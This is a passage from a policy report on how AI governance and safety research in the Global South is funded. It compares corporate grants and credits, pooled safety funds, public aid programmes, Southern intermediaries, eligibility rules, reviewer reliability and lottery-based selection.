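The imbalance is larger across the whole fund. Its first ten grantees were all American. *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe* (Walker, 2023) announced €5 million for Europe and named four more grantees. In April 2026 Google added $15 million, bringing the total to over $35 million, and *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* (Johnson, 2026) named four members of the new cohort. Together these announcements name 23 different organisations (the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington appears twice). Five are in countries that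 the UN classes as developing: the African Leadership University Foundation, the Emirati school, the two Brazilian grantees and CENIA, Chile's national AI centre. Only three of the five are in countries eligible for aid, since the Emirates and Chile are not.

About a fifth of the named organisations are therefore Southern. Their share of the money could be quite different, since Google did not give the amounts of individual grants in these announcements. The list is also incomplete, because Johnson named only "a few" of the 2026 grantees and Google's *The AI Opportunity Fund to build an AI-ready workforce in Asia-Pacific* mentions further Digital Futures grants in that region that this count leaves out.

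Microsoft paid a university, the Geneva Graduate Institute, to run its programme on AI and the "Global Majority", another name for the peoples of the Global South. The institute invited proposals in 2025, with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, as a partner. Under the call, *AI for Global Majority*, proposals had to address data and AI governance or the "diffusion and adoption" of AI. The institute would consider only teams that included women and members of the Global Majority.

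Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI for the Global Majority* lists four winning teams. One is led from Ghana and works on speech recognition, and one is led from Argentina and works on AI owned by cooperatives. The University of Bern leads a project on AI in Indian finance, and the University of Toronto leads one on public health. Half the projects therefore have a Southern lead institution. The rule on team membership could not guarantee a larger share, because a Northern university can meet it by recruiting one colleague. The institute does not state how much it awarded or who chose the winners. Any fund that wants its money to reach Southern institutions should make them the contract holders and publish how much each partner receives.

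OpenAI's largest recent fund for nonprofits excludes those based in the Global South. The OpenAI Foundation's 2026 People-First AI Fund offers $50 million to nonprofits based in the United States, according to fundsforNGOs' *Applications open for People-First AI Fund (United States)* (2026). Donors and journalists shouldn't count such a fund as support for global inclusion, though a foundation may reasonably choose to serve one country.

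### Credits instead of cash

Much of what companies offer the South is access to their own products. In September 2024 the US State Department and eight companies launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, committing a combined total of over $100 million. According to the U.S. Department of State's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024), Amazon pledged $10 million in cloud credits, OpenAI an initial $1 million in credits for its models, and Anthropic up to $1 million in access to its model Claude, for government projects. Nvidia offered $10 million a year in training. Meta offered more than $10 million in support for its open models, partly as advertising credits. Microsoft listed $12 billion for data centres, connectivity and training, most of which would normally count as ordinary business investment.

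None of the eight pledges specifically covered independent research on AI governance or safety. The clearest governance item on the fact sheet was the State Department's own plan to spend $1.2 million on an AI policy framework for members of the Organization of American States. The deadline for expressions of interest in the partnership's support was 31 January 2025, eleven days after a new US administration took office and paused foreign aid.

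Recipients can spend a company's donated credits only on that company's products, so the credits can't cover salaries. They also cost the company less than their face value. These limits may not matter much for building a farming chatbot, but a researcher looking for flaws in the donor's model would be working under the donor's terms of service, on an account the donor can close.

Newer programmes mix credits with cash. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*, a joint 2026 scheme with Google.org, the Gates Foundation and the Masakhane African Languages Hub, suggested up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits for projects applying language technology. Over 60% of the largest suggested award would come as credits for Microsoft's or Google's cloud. Applicants outside Africa were eligible if they had meaningful African partners. Particle.news' *Anthropic, Gates Foundation Commit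 $200 Million to AI Public Goods* reports that, under a separate $200 million agreement, Anthropic supplies credits and technical staff while the foundation pays for grants and programme design. The company therefore does not control the cash, though grantees may still come to depend on its model.

When a company offers credits, a fund manager should record them separately from cash and ask whether grantees may use them to test the company's models and publish what they find.

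### A pooled fund with an outside administrator

The AI Safety Fund is the main company-backed fund for advanced AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created it in late 2023 with several philanthropic donors, and it has had more than $10 million. The companies belong to an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, but an independent nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund and passed the companies' money to researchers.

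The AI Safety Fund's call for biosecurity proposals, *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, stated that the fund was independent of its donors, that criticizing them would not rule out a grant, and that a conflict-of-interest policy applied. The companies still had some part in decisions, however. Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund* reported that Meridian would have an advisory committee of outside experts, grant specialists and representatives of AI companies.

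Meridian, the fund's administrator, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum began managing the fund itself, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The companies' own association now administers money that grantees may use to find dangerous behaviour in the companies' models. Nothing suggests that the companies planned this or that the Forum has misused its position. But a founding agreement should name a successor administrator, or at least say who may appoint one, excluding the donors.

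The AI Safety Fund has done little to include the Global South. At the fund's launch, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* promised support for independent researchers "from around the world". None of the 11 grantees on the Forum's list for the second round, published in December 2025, is from the Global South. The grantees share over $5 million. Nine are American or British research organisations and companies or American universities, one is the University of Toronto, and one is a decentralised-AI institute within the American Cosmos Institute.

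The rules did not exclude Southern applicants. The AI Safety Fund's *AISF AI Agent Evals RFP 1* was open to academic laboratories, nonprofits, independent researchers and mission-driven companies, with budgets of up to $500,000. But projects had to involve work on frontier models and last no more than a year, which favours teams that already have staff and experience. In the first round, the fund approached the grantees itself, which tends to reward existing contacts. The second round drew more than 100 proposals. The Forum's announcement does not include where they came from, so Southern groups may have applied and lost or may never have applied. A fund that wants to fix the problem needs to know which, because groups that lost would need help with proposals or different criteria, while groups that never applied would need better outreach.

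### A public agency

In AI4D, British taxpayers' money passes from FCDO to IDRC and then, after overheads, to grantees. According to FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), an executive committee of one senior official from each agency approves budgets and sets the limits on risk, a management group meets quarterly, and IDRC's staff run the projects day to day. No grantee or Southern government has a seat on the executive committee, even though the programme's theory of change assumes that leadership by Southern organisations produces better results.

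Neither agency sells AI, so each has less reason than a technology company to want a favourable finding about a product, but governments have other interests. For national security reasons, Canada bars its research funders from supporting researchers affiliated with certain "Named Research Organizations". When AI4D planned its expansion into the Indo-Pacific, IDRC had to study how many researchers there had such affiliations. Canada's foreign policy could therefore exclude the regional expert best suited to a project.

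A legislature or finance ministry can also stop the money for reasons unrelated to the programme. *UK aid spending to 2029*, by Britain's aid watchdog ICAI, puts the fall in UK aid at 42% between 2023 and 2027–28. A company can change its plans just as abruptly, but a public agency usually has to explain its decisions publicly. FCDO publishes its spending by category, its scores and some of its problems. None of the company announcements described above gives that much detail.

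Publicly funded programmes can involve companies too. In its first year of British funding, an AI4D grantee organised a conference on AI in Africa with FCDO, Google and the African Leadership University, whose foundation had a Digital Futures grant. Such meetings can be useful, but a policy unit that attends them should tell the ministry it advises who paid for what.

### A Southern intermediary

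Regranting through a Southern organisation adds an intermediary between the donor and the researcher. The people choosing grantees then know the region, can read proposals in its languages and can visit grantees without travelling internationally. Control of the agenda shifts less, because the donor's terms still apply to the regranted money.

In AI4D's Latin American health network, for example, the intermediary is CLIAS, a regional centre for AI and health. CLIAS brought together specialists in gender, ethics and maternal health to guide applicants, and its calls required projects to build gender equality into their design and to involve affected communities. AI4D has the same priorities everywhere else. CLIAS may well share them, but a donor would learn more about whether an intermediary controls its own agenda from a case where CLIAS and AI4D had disagreed.

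The Masakhane hub raises the same question. Masakhane began as a community of African language researchers with its own aims, long before large donors arrived. Devex's *Donors commit 10m to include African languages in AI models* reported that Masakhane was in talks with a group of funders about becoming their African language research hub. FCDO later described a joint £8 million investment with the Gates Foundation in such a hub. The funders' interests closely matched Masakhane's. An equally capable group that wanted to investigate police surveillance would have had no comparable offer.

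Intermediaries can pass on company money too. Google.org paid for an AI training fund in Asia-Pacific, but AVPN, a Singapore-based network of social investors, selected the 49 recipients (Gupta, 2025, *Preparing Asia Pacific's workforce for the AI future*). The fund paid for job skills, not governance research. A company could fund policy grants the same way and give up control over who receives them.

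Southern intermediaries also have conflicts of interest. In a small field, the people choosing grantees have often taught, employed or competed with the applicants. An intermediary that does research may also not want to strengthen a rival. Sensible rules would bar an intermediary's staff from applying, require reviewers from another region on the panel and let rejected applicants complain to someone outside the organisation. The intermediary should also hold the full value of a grant before signing it, so that a donor's withdrawal does not leave it owing money it doesn't have.

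A shortage of suitable organisations limits how far this model can spread. FCDO lists as a risk to AI4D that few African institutions can absorb a large influx of money. IDRC has considered bringing in "higher-capacity" intermediaries to take on funds and strengthen local institutions' financial management. Using Northern intermediaries would give the donor administrative capacity but defeat much of the purpose of regranting. Paying for a Southern organisation's accountants for two years before it takes on the funds would be slower but would build more lasting local capacity.

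### Does company money buy silence?

Critics of company funding fear that it leads researchers to keep quiet or produce favourable work. A company can get favourable research without asking anyone to change a conclusion, by choosing people who already agree with it or funding questions whose answers are unlikely to hurt it. Grantees who hope for another grant may also avoid a subject without anyone telling them to, which is hard to detect because there are no papers to examine.

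There is evidence that funding shapes research agendas. Lin and colleagues review several studies of technology projects with social aims. In earlier interviews by some of the same researchers, staff at community organisations said funders' agendas had influenced their projects' goals, the solutions they considered and what counted as success. Other studies found that funding encouraged nonprofits to adopt data-driven tools, sometimes at the expense of their original missions, and that short timelines left developers less room to consider ethics. This research covers funders in general, so it does not show that company money is worse than a foundation's. It also does not examine whether people report their work honestly.

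The best-known evidence on how funders affect findings comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies, and that standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. The comparison with AI policy research is imperfect, because a drug trial has one product and one measured result, while a paper on AI regulation contains dozens of judgements. This arguably gives sponsors of policy research more room to influence findings, but it also makes their influence harder to measure.

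The company programmes above provide evidence on both sides. Google's American grantees include both the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, and the education arm of a civil rights coalition, so Google did not fund only one political camp. Microsoft's programme pays for the Argentine project, which explores how people could govern AI as a commons instead of as proprietary technology, an approach at odds with Microsoft's business model. But none of Google's six descriptions for Africa, Latin America and the Middle East proposes examining a Google product. Walker, Google's head of global affairs, launched the European grants in a speech that also argued for balancing innovation against regulation, less than two weeks before negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act. The grants were thus closely connected to the company's policy work, although the speech is not evidence that any grantee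 changed its views.

The risk is probably greater in the Global South than these American examples suggest. Unlike Brookings, a digital-rights group in a country with few other funders may not survive the loss of one corporate donor. The government it advises may also be buying cloud services from the same company.

### What safeguards do not prevent

Companies and their grantees can use four common safeguards. Each deals with part of the problem.

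Third-party selection stops a company from rejecting a critic's proposal. Project Liberty, an American technology initiative, gives grants to Sciences Po, Georgetown and Stanford, whose committees select the projects and whose researchers keep full academic freedom. The donor still chose the universities, all Northern, and the broad subject. A third party may also have ties to the donor. In 2024 Microsoft gave money to Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit whose board included Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, for a group of experts who would advise it on AI safety and responsibility. The gift was public and may have paid for excellent advice, but the nonprofit could not independently select projects for a Microsoft fund.

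Publication rights let a grantee publish without the funder's approval. A good contract gives the funder a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to correct errors or point out confidential data, and no power to delay publication after that. This protects existing findings, but it can't stop researchers from deciding not to propose a study, or force a company to keep providing data or model access after an embarrassing result.

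Firewalls separate the people who make grants from those who sell products or lobby. They can keep a sales manager from seeing a draft report on a customer, but they don't change who appoints the head of the philanthropic arm or sets its budget. Grantees may act cautiously if they doubt that the firewall works, and they have reason to doubt it when a company promotes its grants through its public policy office.

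A disclosure statement should name the funder and give the amount, the dates, any credits or seconded staff, and the clauses on publication. Readers still have to guess how much to discount a finding, and the disclosure is often dropped when the findings are summarised. A minister who reads only a two-page brief won't see a footnote in the working paper, so the brief needs the same statement.

The safeguards work better together, and they work best when the company gives up the power to cut off funding. It could pay several years' funding in advance to an independent body, with no company representative on the selection panel and no say over renewals. Companies will like this less, since they would also lose the power to stop a bad project. A prospective grantee can test a weaker arrangement by asking who has publicly criticised the company while holding its grant, and whether they ever got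 another one.

### The Funders Collaborative

Donors also influence one another. IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* announced a funders' group formed in 2023 by IDRC, FCDO, the Gates Foundation and the American aid agency USAID. The group became the AI for Development (AI4D) Funders Collaborative. USAID has since dropped out, and the collaborative now names Germany's development ministry, Japan's aid agency, Community Jameel and Google.org among its conveners. It reports a funding commitment of over $100 million.

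Members agree on a shared strategy, exchange information about opportunities, pool evidence and resolve overlaps between their grants. They may pay for different parts of one project or put money into a common fund. Small groups called "sprints" design joint initiatives. FCDO credits the Collaborative with bringing Gates and USAID money into a computing project, and with the joint investment in African languages. A database of early AI innovations funded by IDRC, Gates, USAID and the German agency GIZ lets members see what the others have already tried.

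Coordination clearly helps when many donors are pursuing few institutions, because otherwise the same few people could spend much of their time reporting to different donors on similar work. For example, Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana hosts an AI4D laboratory that has worked with Google and has French embassy funding, and one of the university's professors leads a project in Microsoft's programme.

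Funders that share a strategy may all neglect the same subjects. The Collaborative lists responsible governance as one of its aims, but none of its current sprints is specifically about governance or AI safety. They cover local languages, computing, gender and inclusion, evaluation, and agriculture. Members can still fund governance and safety separately, as IDRC and FCDO do. But if they rely on the sprints to find new projects, an auditor of welfare algorithms may have no funder to approach. Overlap between funders also helps applicants in a way that funders may not notice. When three donors work independently, a group that one of them turns down can still apply to the other two. It loses that option if the three have agreed that only one of them will cover its subject.

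Shared evidence can further narrow what donors fund. The Collaborative led to the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, a £2.75 million programme that funds research on which AI tools work and for whom. IDRC lists itself, FCDO, Community Jameel and Google.org as co-financiers and says the alliance will track who is working on what. J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials, is a partner and also receives Google.org support for AI evaluations. A technology company is thus helping to pay for evidence that may guide several donors' choices. Careful trials can protect individual results from the company's influence, but they do less to protect the choice of what to study. Trials are also much better suited to evaluating a tutoring app than a new law.

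FCDO has removed an output on bringing funders together around a common vision from the indicators it uses to judge AI4D. The review therefore praises the Collaborative's joint announcements without a target to judge them against. Better measures would be the number of duplicate reports that grantees no longer have to write and the number of proposals that every member rejected. To limit how far the shared strategy narrows what gets funded, each member could keep perhaps a fifth of its AI budget outside it and let different people decide how to spend that money. Some of these grants would duplicate others, but that is acceptable if unfashionable proposals get a second reader.

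## Setting eligibility and choosing partners

Eligibility rules determine whose proposals are read. They cover the country list, legal status, who must lead, what Northern partners may do, language, track record and co-funding. Six calls for proposals show how much these rules differ between funders.

IDRC's *Call for concept notes* (2025) invited AI4D research on how AI affects jobs, productivity and inequality in Africa. *Microgrants*, from the Pulitzer Center, an American journalism nonprofit, offered small sums to civil society groups and academics to build on its AI reporting. African Eye Report's *Global South Alliance Launches Fund to Support Research on Datafication and Democracy* describes the second edition of the Datafication and Democracy Fund, run by a coalition of 26 digital-rights organisations. A+ Alliance's *Incubating Feminist AI* (2023) sought teams to redesign the algorithms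 that allocate welfare, housing or school places. In 2026 the Science Granting Councils Initiative, a platform of 20 national research councils in sub-Saharan Africa, opened a call with AI as one of five themes. University of Malawi's *SGCI–STISA 2034 Multilateral Research Call* gives the fullest account of its rules. Of the six calls, only Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) is about the safety of advanced AI. It sought work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI development safer.

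| Call | Who could lead | Partners elsewhere | First application |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4D | An organisation registered in one of 46 sub-Saharan countries | Up to four, from anywhere, could receive money | Up to 3,900 words, with CVs, letters, registration papers and a budget |
| Pulitzer Center microgrants | A registered civil society group, or an academic at an institution, in Africa, Latin America, or South or Southeast Asia | No published rule | Online form, CVs and letters of recommendation |
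| Datafication and Democracy Fund | A non-profit based in the Global South | No published rule | One-page letter, five-page proposal and a budget |
| A+ Alliance | A team from at least two disciplines whose main authors live in the Global South | Could join but not lead | Up to 3,500 words, with CVs |
| Science Granting Councils | A university or public research body, with partners from at least two other participating countries | Could help, but not receive money | Four answers of up to 500 words, CVs and signed letters from every institution |
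| Astralis | No fixed country list, but the examples are all rich countries | No fixed country list | Under an hour's work |

### Country and legal status

IDRC based its country list on World Bank income classes, its own grant-making experience, its agreements with governments, and outside restrictions on what a lead organisation can do, so a country may be missing because it is difficult to pay someone there. Somalia and Sudan were not on the list. Applicants in 15 of the 46 listed countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Ethiopia, were eligible but might need further approval within IDRC. Djibouti was listed twice, once with the warning about further approval and once without it.

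Regional lists leave gaps between them. The Pulitzer Center's regions excluded Lebanon and Jordan, while the A+ Alliance's 2023 round covered the Middle East and North Africa but required at least one partner in that region, Southeast Asia, or Latin America and the Caribbean. In the granting councils' call, each council funds only the themes it has chosen. Malawi's council chose agriculture and energy, so a Malawian AI researcher cannot join the AI theme even though Malawi takes part in the call. The AI theme is also a poor fit for governance research, because ICTworks describes the theme's two branches as AI applications, and skills and entrepreneurship.

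Funders of advanced AI safety usually have looser formal rules. Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, was open worldwide and to individual researchers, though its ban on lobbying and efforts to influence legislation would exclude much of what a policy unit does. Informal preferences can matter more. Astralis gave ten countries as examples of middle powers, including Britain and Singapore, and none is eligible for aid. An Indian or Brazilian group could easily argue that its country is a middle power, but a Senegalese group would have to convince the funder of this before anyone considered its project. Foresight Institute's *Local Compute* strongly prioritises applicants who will work in person at its hubs, which its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists as San Francisco, Berlin and, most recently, Cape Town.

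Rules on legal status exclude a different set of applicants. AI4D accepted only organisations that can sign contracts in their own name, which ruled out individuals and unregistered collectives. Ministries and UN agencies were also ineligible. Requiring registration also gives governments influence over a fund's choices, since some refuse to register their critics, and an Indian nonprofit needs official permission to accept foreign money. Where IDRC has a cooperation agreement with a government, it may also need that government's approval for each project, and it can abandon a project that isn't approved within six months. A ministry could therefore block a study of its own algorithm by withholding approval.

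The granting councils are stricter. Only universities, public research organisations and government research institutions may apply, according to the *SGCI Multilateral Research Call*, a notice from KNUST, the Ghanaian university that hosts an AI4D laboratory. This rule excludes digital-rights groups such as those that brought the Buenos Aires facial recognition case. Principal investigators must also hold full-time posts, which rules out consultants and part-time lecturers. The A+ Alliance, by contrast, admitted activists and researchers working independently. If a funder cannot legally pay an informal group, a registered organisation can hold the money for the group, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship.

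### Who leads and who holds the budget

IDRC signs a contract only with the lead institution, which then pays its partners. This gives the African lead formal control. But the call set no limit on the partners' share of the funding, so a European university could do most of the work and receive most of the money while the African institution handled the reporting. IDRC also promised "greater preference" to projects led by Southern researchers, but its scoring sheet included no marks for Southern leadership, so reviewers who followed it could not apply the preference.

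The granting councils' rules allow non-African organisations to collaborate but not to receive money, directly or indirectly. This keeps the whole budget in African institutions, but it also prevents an African laboratory from paying a non-African university for specialist help with tasks such as attacking a model's safeguards.

Most of these rules restrict researchers from the region who work abroad. An Ethiopian legal scholar employed in Germany could join an AI4D consortium but not lead it, and could not be a main author under the A+ rules. The granting councils could not pay the scholar through a German employer. Excluding people who have left is defensible if a fund exists to strengthen institutions in the region, but it also loses some who would return for a well-funded project. A better rule might let them lead if they take a post in the region before the grant starts, and cap the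 share of the grant going to institutions elsewhere at perhaps a fifth.

Some applicants with Northern ties still win funding. In its first edition, the Datafication and Democracy Fund supported an Indian project on police databases whose team included two Cambridge researchers, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Datafication and Democracy Fund welcomes five organizations from the Global South*. Pulitzer Center (2025) mentioned fellowships at Stanford and Hamburg when introducing André Ramiro, who won a microgrant. His project is a guide to help low-income Latin Americans contest automated welfare decisions, and few people would want a residence rule to exclude it.

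### Language, track record and co-funding

AI4D accepted applications in English and French, and allowed about 15% more words in French, which is usually wordier. Its list of eligible countries included five Portuguese-speaking ones, but their researchers could not apply in Portuguese. The Datafication and Democracy Fund accepted only English, although one of its three managing organisations is Brazilian. Data Privacy Brasil's *Datafication and Democracy Fund awards new round of Global South projects* lists nine winners for 2026, and none is based in a French- or Arabic-speaking country. The language rule may not be the reason, since few groups from those countries might have applied anyway. Machine translation is now cheap enough for a funder to accept initial applications in any major language and pay a speaker of that language to check the shortlisted ones.

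Track-record rules make sense for large grants but are sometimes too demanding for small ones. For a microgrant of at most $4,000, the Pulitzer Center wanted a history of successful joint projects and the capacity to manage money from an international organisation. A new group with a good idea would struggle to show either. AI4D gave 15% of its marks to the team, partly for internationally recognised publications, and asked applicants about any experience of managing similar sums. The A+ Alliance let teams meet its requirement for AI research experience through any member, so a women's group could qualify by recruiting a computer scientist, and the Alliance offered to help find one.

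Requiring co-funding excludes applicants without reserves. AI4D, the Pulitzer Center and the A+ Alliance did not require applicants to match the grant. However, AI4D listed local contributions and donated resources among its supplementary criteria, which favours universities that can offer office space and staff time. A fund that needs partners to contribute should treat these contributions as a budget requirement and not score applicants on them.

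### Ways of choosing

Funders that choose by invitation save unsuccessful applicants' time and can protect groups that would be in danger if their government knew they had applied. But they also tend to choose people they already know, as the AI Safety Fund may have done in its first round. Pulitzer Center's *Grant Will Fund Teams Working Together To Examine AI's Impact on Communities* (2026) describes a closed call in August 2026 that gave teams 16 days from the announcement to apply. Each team needed at least one journalist and one academic or member of a civil society organisation, so groups that already had such a partner had a clear advantage.

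Open calls reach people the funder doesn't already know, but they waste a lot of applicants' work. The Pulitzer Center chose 13 microgrants from 160 applications. The Datafication and Democracy Fund chose five of 60 in its first edition and nine of more than 80 in its second. If each Pulitzer Center applicant spent two working days on the form and letters, together they spent 320 days competing for at most $52,000.

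Two-stage calls should reduce that waste, but only if the first stage is short. AI4D's first stage was long. Its concept notes could run to 3,900 words, and IDRC staff scored them on the full set of criteria. Shortlisted teams then had a month to write a complete proposal for peer reviewers. The granting councils asked for about half as much text, but applicants had to assemble a consortium in three countries and collect signatures before knowing whether anyone was interested. NRF Kenya's *SGCI STISA 2034 Multi-Country Research Call* and IDRC's *Supporting STISA 2034* allow three to five institutions in total, while the University of Malawi's notice allows a lead and five others, so a team that relied on the Malawi notice could have recruited one partner too many. Astralis, by contrast, used a form that takes an hour to complete, and planned to reply within four weeks and decide within eight.

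Regional bodies can also nominate candidates. The A+ Alliance's regional hubs read the first applications, and the organisers met promising teams before sending up to six per region to a scientific committee. The granting councils' national members have a similar role, since full proposals pass through them. Nominators know researchers who do good work but publish little in English. But they may favour friends, and a state research council may be reluctant to put forward a study of state surveillance.

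### How far reviewers agree

Every route requires someone to compare proposals of similar quality, and research on scientific grants shows that reviewers do this unreliably. Wang (2026) reviews the evidence in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. In Australia, Graves and colleagues simulated different draws of reviewers for 2,705 applications. They found that 59% of the 620 funded projects would have been rejected in some draws, and that only 9% of all applications were funded in every draw. In an earlier study of another competition, the top-ranked proposal would have fallen below the funding cutoff between 9% and 35% of the time, depending on which two reviewers read it.

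Panel meetings do not reliably make scores more consistent. When two randomly formed panels scored the same 65 proposals, their scores after discussion agreed no more closely than the averages of their members' scores beforehand. Averaging the scores of several reviewers does help. In a study of 1,561 reviews, the average score predicted the funding board's decisions far better than a single reviewer's score did, with no material gain beyond four reviewers. A small fund could therefore reasonably pay for three or four independent reviews and skip the meeting.

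It is less clear whether high scores identify the projects that later succeed. At an American heart research institute, the ranking of 6,873 funded grants predicted which would produce a highly cited paper barely better than chance. That study had no results for rejected applications, so scores may still separate good proposals from bad ones. The same institute once used stimulus money to fund 165 projects that ranked below its usual funding cutoff, and they earned about as many citations per dollar as those above it.

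### Drawing lots above a quality bar

Some funders draw lots among proposals that reviewers cannot rank against each other. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* reports that their strongest motive is fairness, since a draw does not depend on an applicant's institution, location, race or gender. But reviewers still decide which proposals enter the draw, so a group they mark down for its obscure address can be excluded before it takes place.

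In the simplest version, reviewers reject weak proposals and the funder chooses among the rest by lottery. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the European Research Council, the British Academy and New Zealand's Health Research Council have used this method. However, it can let a barely adequate proposal beat one that every reviewer thought clearly better. Wellcome, a British health foundation, avoided this by sorting applications into gold, silver and bronze groups, as *The Luck of the Draw* describes. The committee gave gold applications top priority, set bronze ones aside, and used a published computer script to choose among the silver. In a trial by Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, a jury read anonymised proposals and chose its favourites, then entered the other good ones in a draw (*To fund or not to fund?*).

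The Swiss National Science Foundation restricts the draw further, to proposals of similar quality whose range of likely ranks crosses the funding line. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) estimates each proposal's expected rank and the uncertainty around it. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that Swiss fellowship panels used random selection for 8 of 134 applications, and that members with reservations became more comfortable with it over time.

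*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) surveyed people who had applied to the New Zealand scheme and found that supporters of lotteries outnumbered opponents by about two to one. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* warns that lotteries could still damage public trust and frustrate researchers who want funding to follow merit. The risk might be greatest for aid agencies, which have to explain to a legislature why a particular group got the money.

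Wang's own results count against drawing lots too widely. The study ranked 10,625 papers rejected by a machine-learning conference according to several rules, then compared how often other researchers later cited the top ones. Choosing the papers with the highest average scores beat a lottery for every selection size tested. The study also tested a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the others would reject. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a lottery when the number selected was a tenth of the papers accepted that year. Average scores therefore help predict citations even among rejected papers. But Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, while most funders draw only from proposals that met a minimum standard. Citations are also a poor measure for a fund that wants to find unknown people.

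Lotteries with sharp boundaries also bring back some of the arbitrariness they are supposed to remove. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested existing designs on real reviews from two AI conferences and the Swiss foundation. A one-point change by one reviewer could change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points, because it moved the applicant into or out of the draw. They propose a graded lottery, in which the chance rises steadily with the score:

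chance = *w* × score + *b*, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1.

The funder chooses *w*, which sets how much each extra point matters. It then adjusts *b* until the chances add up to the number of grants. The rule is close to a lottery among everyone when *w* is very small, and the grants go to the top scores when *w* is very large.

### Why money gathers in a few institutions

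A first grant makes the next one easier to win because it pays for publications and audited accounts and gives the group experience with similar sums to cite in its next application. Luck can start this process, since a group that narrowly won its first competition may have been no better than one that narrowly lost. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* describes how such early successes accumulate into large differences in funding. Reviewers add to the effect. Wang cites an experiment in which evaluators gave lower marks to work further from their own field, and a reviewer in London may work in a field far from that of a land-records project in rural India.

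Large universities also have staff to help win grants. For the granting councils' deadline of 25 September 2026, the University of Cape Town (UCT)'s *Call for applications* set internal dates from 21 August for budget checks and approvals. KNUST's grants office offered help with finding partners and writing proposals. A small college outside the capital has to manage the same paperwork with a lecturer and perhaps a bookkeeper. UCT already hosts AI4D's computing cluster and leads its safety hub, so its staff also know what IDRC looks for.

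Small funds can also choose the same grantee. PolicyLab Africa, a Nigerian organisation, won both a Pulitzer Center microgrant and a Datafication and Democracy Fund grant for 2026. The two projects are different, and PolicyLab may have written the best proposals. Still, reviewers at each fund could have asked whether an equally good applicant had no other offer.

Funders have several ways to spread the money:

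- **Quotas.** The A+ Alliance's limit of six shortlisted proposals per region stopped one region from filling the list. A quota for provinces or languages would do the same within a country, though a strict one can force reviewers to take a weak proposal.
- **A first-time track.** AI4D, the Pulitzer Center and the A+ Alliance reserved no grants for newcomers. A fund could set aside a fifth of its awards for groups that have never held a foreign grant, and judge them only against one another.
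- **Local reviewers.** They can tell whether a group has real access to a ministry or a neighbourhood. They are also more likely to know the applicants. One winner from the Datafication and Democracy Fund, Argentina's ADC, belongs to the coalition that runs it, though not to the three-member committee that chose the winners.
- **Short forms.** The Datafication and Democracy Fund asked for six pages and a budget, and its winners include an association from a *quilombola* territory in Brazil, a community descended from people who escaped slavery. One case does not prove that the form made the difference.
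- **Help with applications.** IDRC recorded its information session in English and French, and the Pulitzer Center held a live question session. These help people who have already heard about the call. Paying a regional organisation to comment on drafts would help more, as long as that organisation does not also score them.

### Do new grantees carry more risk?

A common objection to funding unfamiliar groups is that they are more likely to lose money, miss deadlines or produce poor work. The concern is fair, since a new organisation may have one signatory on its bank account and nobody who has written a financial report. Before confirming a grant, IDRC asks for recent financial statements, preferably audited, and manuals on staffing, finance and purchasing. If it finds weaknesses, it can require the applicant to partner with another institution. These requirements are reasonable for grants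 of up to CAD 1 million, but they tend to direct funding back to institutions that already have such manuals.

No published figures appear to compare how often new and established grantees fail in this field, so the extra risk of funding new ones is unknown. Established grantees carry a different risk, since a popular institute with five donors may give each project to its most junior researcher. A funder can also limit its losses by funding in stages. The A+ Alliance planned to fund up to nine papers or prototypes in 2023, then up to three prototypes and finally one pilot, so no team would receive the larger sums before it had delivered something. But competing for each stage took time that teams could have spent on their projects.

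Some risks fall on the grantee. If a drivers' collective publishes evidence against its platform, its members could lose their accounts, which is far more serious than a late report. A fund that recruits such groups should offer them legal advice from the start.

### Five applicants under two sets of rules

Suppose a fund has two grants for research on automated decisions in one country, and reviewers give each of five applicants marks out of ten. Under Rules A, applicants must be registered organisations in the country, and the weights are those in AI4D's 2025 call: relevance 30%, research quality 25%, plans for getting findings used 10%, team 15%, feasibility 10% and budget 10%. Under Rules B, unregistered groups and researchers abroad can also apply if a local institution holds the money, and the weights are relevance 30%, quality 20%, use 30%, team 5%, feasibility 10% and budget 5%.

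| Applicant | Relevance | Quality | Use | Team | Feasibility | Budget | Rules A | Rules B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre in the capital | 7 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 8 | **80.5** | 72.0 |
| Think tank in the capital with a European partner | 8 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 | **78.5** | 74.0 |
| Digital-rights group in a provincial city, new to grants | 9 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 74.5 | **81.0** |
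| Unregistered drivers' collective | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 | Barred (70.5) | **78.0** |
| Researcher from the country, employed abroad | 8 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 7 | Barred (77.0) | 68.0 |

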